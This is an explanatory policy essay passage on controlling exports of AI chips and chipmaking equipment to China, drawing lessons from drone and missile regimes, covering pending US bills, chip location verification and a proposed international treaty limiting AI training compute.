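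The default if officials miss the date or can't agree matters even more. The Wassenaar Arrangement's civilian drone controls were due to lapse in 2004 unless every member voted to renew them, so any member could have ended them. A control that continues until someone changes it is safer from vetoes but more likely to become outdated.

The AI Overwatch Act would set such a date by barring sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. An administration could not lift the ban by changing officials' default answer to licence applications, as happened with the H200 in January. Congress would also have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. This power could constrain an administration, since lawmakers have used their influence over arms sales to keep American drones from Turkey and the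 UAE.

Another option is to tie the limit to the best chip on sale, for example by restricting any chip with more than a quarter of the best chip's TPP. When the H100 was the best chip, the limit would have been 3,958, which would have restricted the A100 (4,992) but not the H20 (2,368). With the B200 as the best chip, at about 36,000, the limit would rise to about 9,000 and China could buy the A100. It could buy the H100 once the best chip's TPP reached 63,328.

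Such a rule would not become outdated as chips improved, but it would commit Washington to selling China better and better chips. Buyers could also link more of the older chips to make up for their weaker performance, so the rule would need a cap on quantity. And it would protect only the US lead, without keeping any particular dangerous capability out of China's reach.

The Trump administration has tried an informal version. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Five months later the president agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is one generation behind the company's best.

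### Rules about the buyer and the user

The MTCR guidelines apply the same presumption of denial to a large drone whether the buyer is Jordan or North Korea, and their payload limit gave manufacturers a figure to design around. A rule based on the recipient avoids both problems, since Nvidia cannot change where its customer has its headquarters by redesigning a chip. It also lets a government sell freely to allies, as Karako wants the rules for missiles to do.

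It is hard to find out who the recipient is, because companies can hide their ownership or set up new subsidiaries within weeks. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them. About a month later the United States agreed to suspend the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. Rules that name a country's companies are easy to trade away, because that country will offer something to have them removed.

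The Remote Access Security Act would give controls on users a firmer legal basis than BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access, which is open to challenge because of BIS's earlier opinions on renting. The bill would let the government require licences when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network from another location. It would not ban anything itself, but licence requirements under it could cover a Chinese company's use of chips inside the United States, which the November rule does not cover.

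The House passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act now contains language, backed by Senator Dave McCormick, on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. If the final text covers only overseas data centres, Chinese companies could still use chips in American ones.

Cloud companies would have to check their customers. They could manage this for a customer renting a thousand chips for months, but it is much harder to check millions of people asking a model questions, as Anthropic found in June.

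### Agreements among suppliers

The MTCR partners promised to consult each other before selling a buyer something another partner had refused to sell it. This worked poorly for drones because China, Israel and Iran had not made the promise. A similar promise could work better for chipmaking machines, because so few countries can supply them that a refused buyer would have almost no other source.

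Wassenaar has only a weak version of this policy. A member that approves a sale another member has refused must report it within 60 days, by which time the goods may already have shipped. An agreement for chipmaking equipment would need to require consultation before a sale is approved, and sometimes a Dutch or Japanese company would lose an order because of an American judgement.

The agreement would also have to cover changes of policy. In 2020 the United States removed the presumption of denial for a class of drones while still keeping its promise to notify partners of individual sales. A stronger agreement would require each government to consult the others before changing its default licensing policy. The United States might object, since under that rule it would have had to consult the Dutch and Japanese governments before allowing H200 sales to China.

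A small group of suppliers could also add controls without Russia's consent. BIS took a step towards this in September 2024, when it restricted quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment that Wassenaar had not agreed to list. It let companies export these items without a licence to countries that had adopted equivalent controls, which rewards governments for adopting them. The group can also include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips but belongs to none of the four main export control regimes.

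The United States and its allies had no formal group of this kind for AI chips in December 2026. Creating one would probably strengthen the old complaint that export regimes are cartels of rich countries. But that complaint did little to stop the MTCR from working in its early years, whereas vetoes now block changes to the regimes' lists.

### Chipmaking equipment and the MATCH Act

The MTCR's ban on exporting factories has survived every American reinterpretation of the drone rule. The MATCH Act would apply the same principle to chips by restricting the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment in China, including machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their controls. *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, explains that if they don't, Washington could place foreign machines under American controls.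 Washington has some leverage over ASML, which makes light sources for its machines in San Diego.

The rules on servicing could matter as much as those on sales. A ban on new sales does not affect the machines that Chinese factories have stockpiled, but those machines need spare parts and skilled maintenance, so restricting service would gradually reduce what they can produce. Negotiators have softened this part of the bill. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the current one would require it to get American permission.

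IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of the company's sales are at risk. ASML argues that a blockade would speed up the development of Chinese machines. The Dutch parliament similarly warned Congress that the United States could undermine the technological advantage it wants to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

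Canada's suspension of camera exports to Turkey is a reason to take ASML's argument seriously, though a lithography machine is far harder to replace than a camera. The argument is stronger for the older deep ultraviolet machines that China can still buy than for the extreme ultraviolet machines it has never been able to get. If ASML could no longer sell the older machines to China, Chinese toolmakers would gain customers they now have to compete for.

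The greater risk may be to cooperation among allies, because a government that tightens its rules under threat has less reason to enforce them well. The Dutch government already restricts some of these machines, but it wants to decide for itself what Dutch companies may export. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

The bill's prospects worsened soon after Scott's endorsement. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the bill was too broad and said Congress might leave it out of the defence bill. The Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington to lobby against it. Gallego still expected enough support in Congress to keep limiting China's access to advanced chip technology.

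### Checks built into chips

Buyers of large drones promise not to pass them on, and the MTCR has no way to check. But AI chips sit in data centres with permanent network connections, so the exporter could check their location remotely.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a server. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes less than 5 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 500 km away by cable, so a server in Singapore could confirm that a chip was just across the border in Malaysia. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

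A smuggler can delay the chip's answer but cannot make it travel faster. Otherwise, the smuggler can only extract the secret key, which good hardware makes difficult, or disconnect the chip. Someone therefore has to investigate chips that stop answering, including many with innocent faults. The method locates the chip, not its user, so a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents would pass.

The Chip Security Act would require Commerce to make exporters use some method of detecting diversion. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chips as options. Commerce could choose any of them, so the law might lead to a reliable technical check or to more paperwork.

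A House committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). One of the bill's supporters on the House Foreign Affairs Committee said it had benefited from the administration's technical help and from industry feedback. The bill also became slower during this process. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the committee's March 2026 text with the original.

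| Step | May 2025 text | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a basic check | 180 days after enactment | 1 year |
| Companies must report failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Commerce assesses stronger checks | 1 year | 2 years |
| Commerce requires stronger checks | Mandatory | Optional, up to 2 years after the assessment |

If the bill became law in December 2026 with these deadlines, basic checks would be due by the end of 2027 and stronger ones might not arrive until late 2030. Rehman, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, also objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, since a smuggler who knows the date can move the evidence.

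The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this, but its later actions support Foster's account. At the end of November, it announced that companies renting out its chips abroad would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software.

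The security objection is harder to dismiss. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that hidden access or remote shut-off switches would give hackers and hostile governments a way to attack the chips. This is a strong argument against a remote switch, since one stolen key could disable data centres around the world. It is weaker against a location check, which only has to report where a chip is, though any privileged software that customers cannot remove adds some risk.

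The privacy risk is mostly to companies and governments, because a data centre chip reveals little about any individual. Regular signals from chips could give Nvidia or the US government a detailed map of other countries' computing infrastructure. Chinese regulators have already voiced suspicions about back doors in Nvidia's H20 chip, and customers elsewhere might prefer chips that send no signals. Limiting what the signal contains and letting outsiders inspect the software would help.

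Checks could make controls less burdensome for honest buyers. The original *Chip Security Act* (Rep. Huizenga's office, 2025) suggested that checks could allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to more countries. But they would do little about chips already in China, since the requirement applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad.

### A binding agreement on compute

All these designs are meant to limit what rivals can get. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would limit the United States as well. The treaty would stop progress, possibly for decades, towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, until researchers knew how to make it safe. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit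 organisation that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The upper limit is a hundredth of the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, and DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴, would have exceeded it. Companies could keep using existing models, but they would have to put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility.

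| | MTCR | Proposed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Political understanding | Binding treaty |
| What it restricts | Exports | Training, some research and chips at home, plus exports to non-members |
| Who applies the limits | Each government | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |
| How the limits change | Consensus of 35 partners | Consensus of the United States and China, though the technical body's head can make urgent changes for 30 days |
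| Checks on compliance | None | Chip tracking, resident inspectors and up to 20 challenge inspections per country a year |
| Leaving | At will | A year's notice and removal or destruction of large chip clusters |

An American president could not reinterpret this treaty the way Trump reinterpreted the drone rule, because Chinese inspectors would also have to approve each large training run. A conference every three years would review whether the treaty was working, and the technical body would test permitted models to see whether the limits needed to change.

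Those limits would quickly become outdated if research continued. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so 16 of them running at half speed would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. After four years, the same ability would take about 1.2 × 10²² operations, which the 16 chips could perform in under three weeks. The draft therefore also bans research that would make advanced AI more efficient, a ban that Scher and colleagues consider regrettable but necessary.

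The agreement's proponents acknowledge that it would mean giving up useful technology and the American lead, risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors, and creating tools that authoritarian governments could misuse. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb data centres in countries that broke the limits.

Another gap in the draft is that its most important members could block inspections of their own sites. A challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of the executive council, which initially consists of the United States and China. The draft relies on each country's intelligence services and on whistleblowers to detect cheating.

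Binding law does not guarantee that controls will last, either. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987, the year the voluntary MTCR began. The treaty had inspections and no expiry date, but it ended after the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, while the MTCR is still in place.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) makes a related proposal for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with chips reporting their computation to it directly. Countries that joined could get technical support, while export controls would limit access to advanced chips for those that stayed out. This would give governments an incentive to join that the MTCR did not offer most drone buyers, since accepting its rules did not entitle them to buy an American Reaper.

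Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They suggest starting with hotlines between Washington and Beijing, shared information on large data centres and better tracking of chips. The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep a record of where exported chips are and who uses them. Rehman wants to make that record compulsory, partly because treaty inspectors could use it later.

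### Using the delay

A more modest view is that controls need to last only long enough for others to prepare, and Sytsma recommends using them this way. Keeping weights closed provides a delay of perhaps six months to a year, which is long enough for some preparations. Software companies can fix the flaws that the newest models find, but hospitals, utilities and small businesses then have to install the fixes, which often takes longer than writing them.

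Defences against biological weapons take longer to build. Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen every customer and sequence, health agencies would need ways to detect an unfamiliar disease early, and governments would have to stockpile protective equipment and prepare to make vaccines quickly. AI developers also need to secure their weights against theft and test models properly before release, and export controls don't fund any of these measures.

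The drone record is discouraging here. In 2003 Gormley and Speier warned that attackers could exhaust expensive air defences with cheap drones. Nearly two decades later Ukraine faced this problem when Russia began launching Iranian Shaheds, and had to develop cheap defences during the war. The MTCR barely covered such small drones, so it did little to cause that delay, but governments still had time to act on the warning.

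Scher and colleagues doubt that defences would be enough even if governments built them. Some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may always cost much less than the defence. Even where defenders should eventually win, as they might in computer security, attackers could have capable AI before anyone has secured the systems they target. Superintelligence might also produce weapons that nobody has thought to defend against.

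These are good reasons not to rely on defences alone, but weaker reasons to neglect them, since fixing a hospital's software is worthwhile whether or not a treaty follows. Patching software would not solve the harder problem of making superintelligence itself safe. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, while the safety research they want could take decades.
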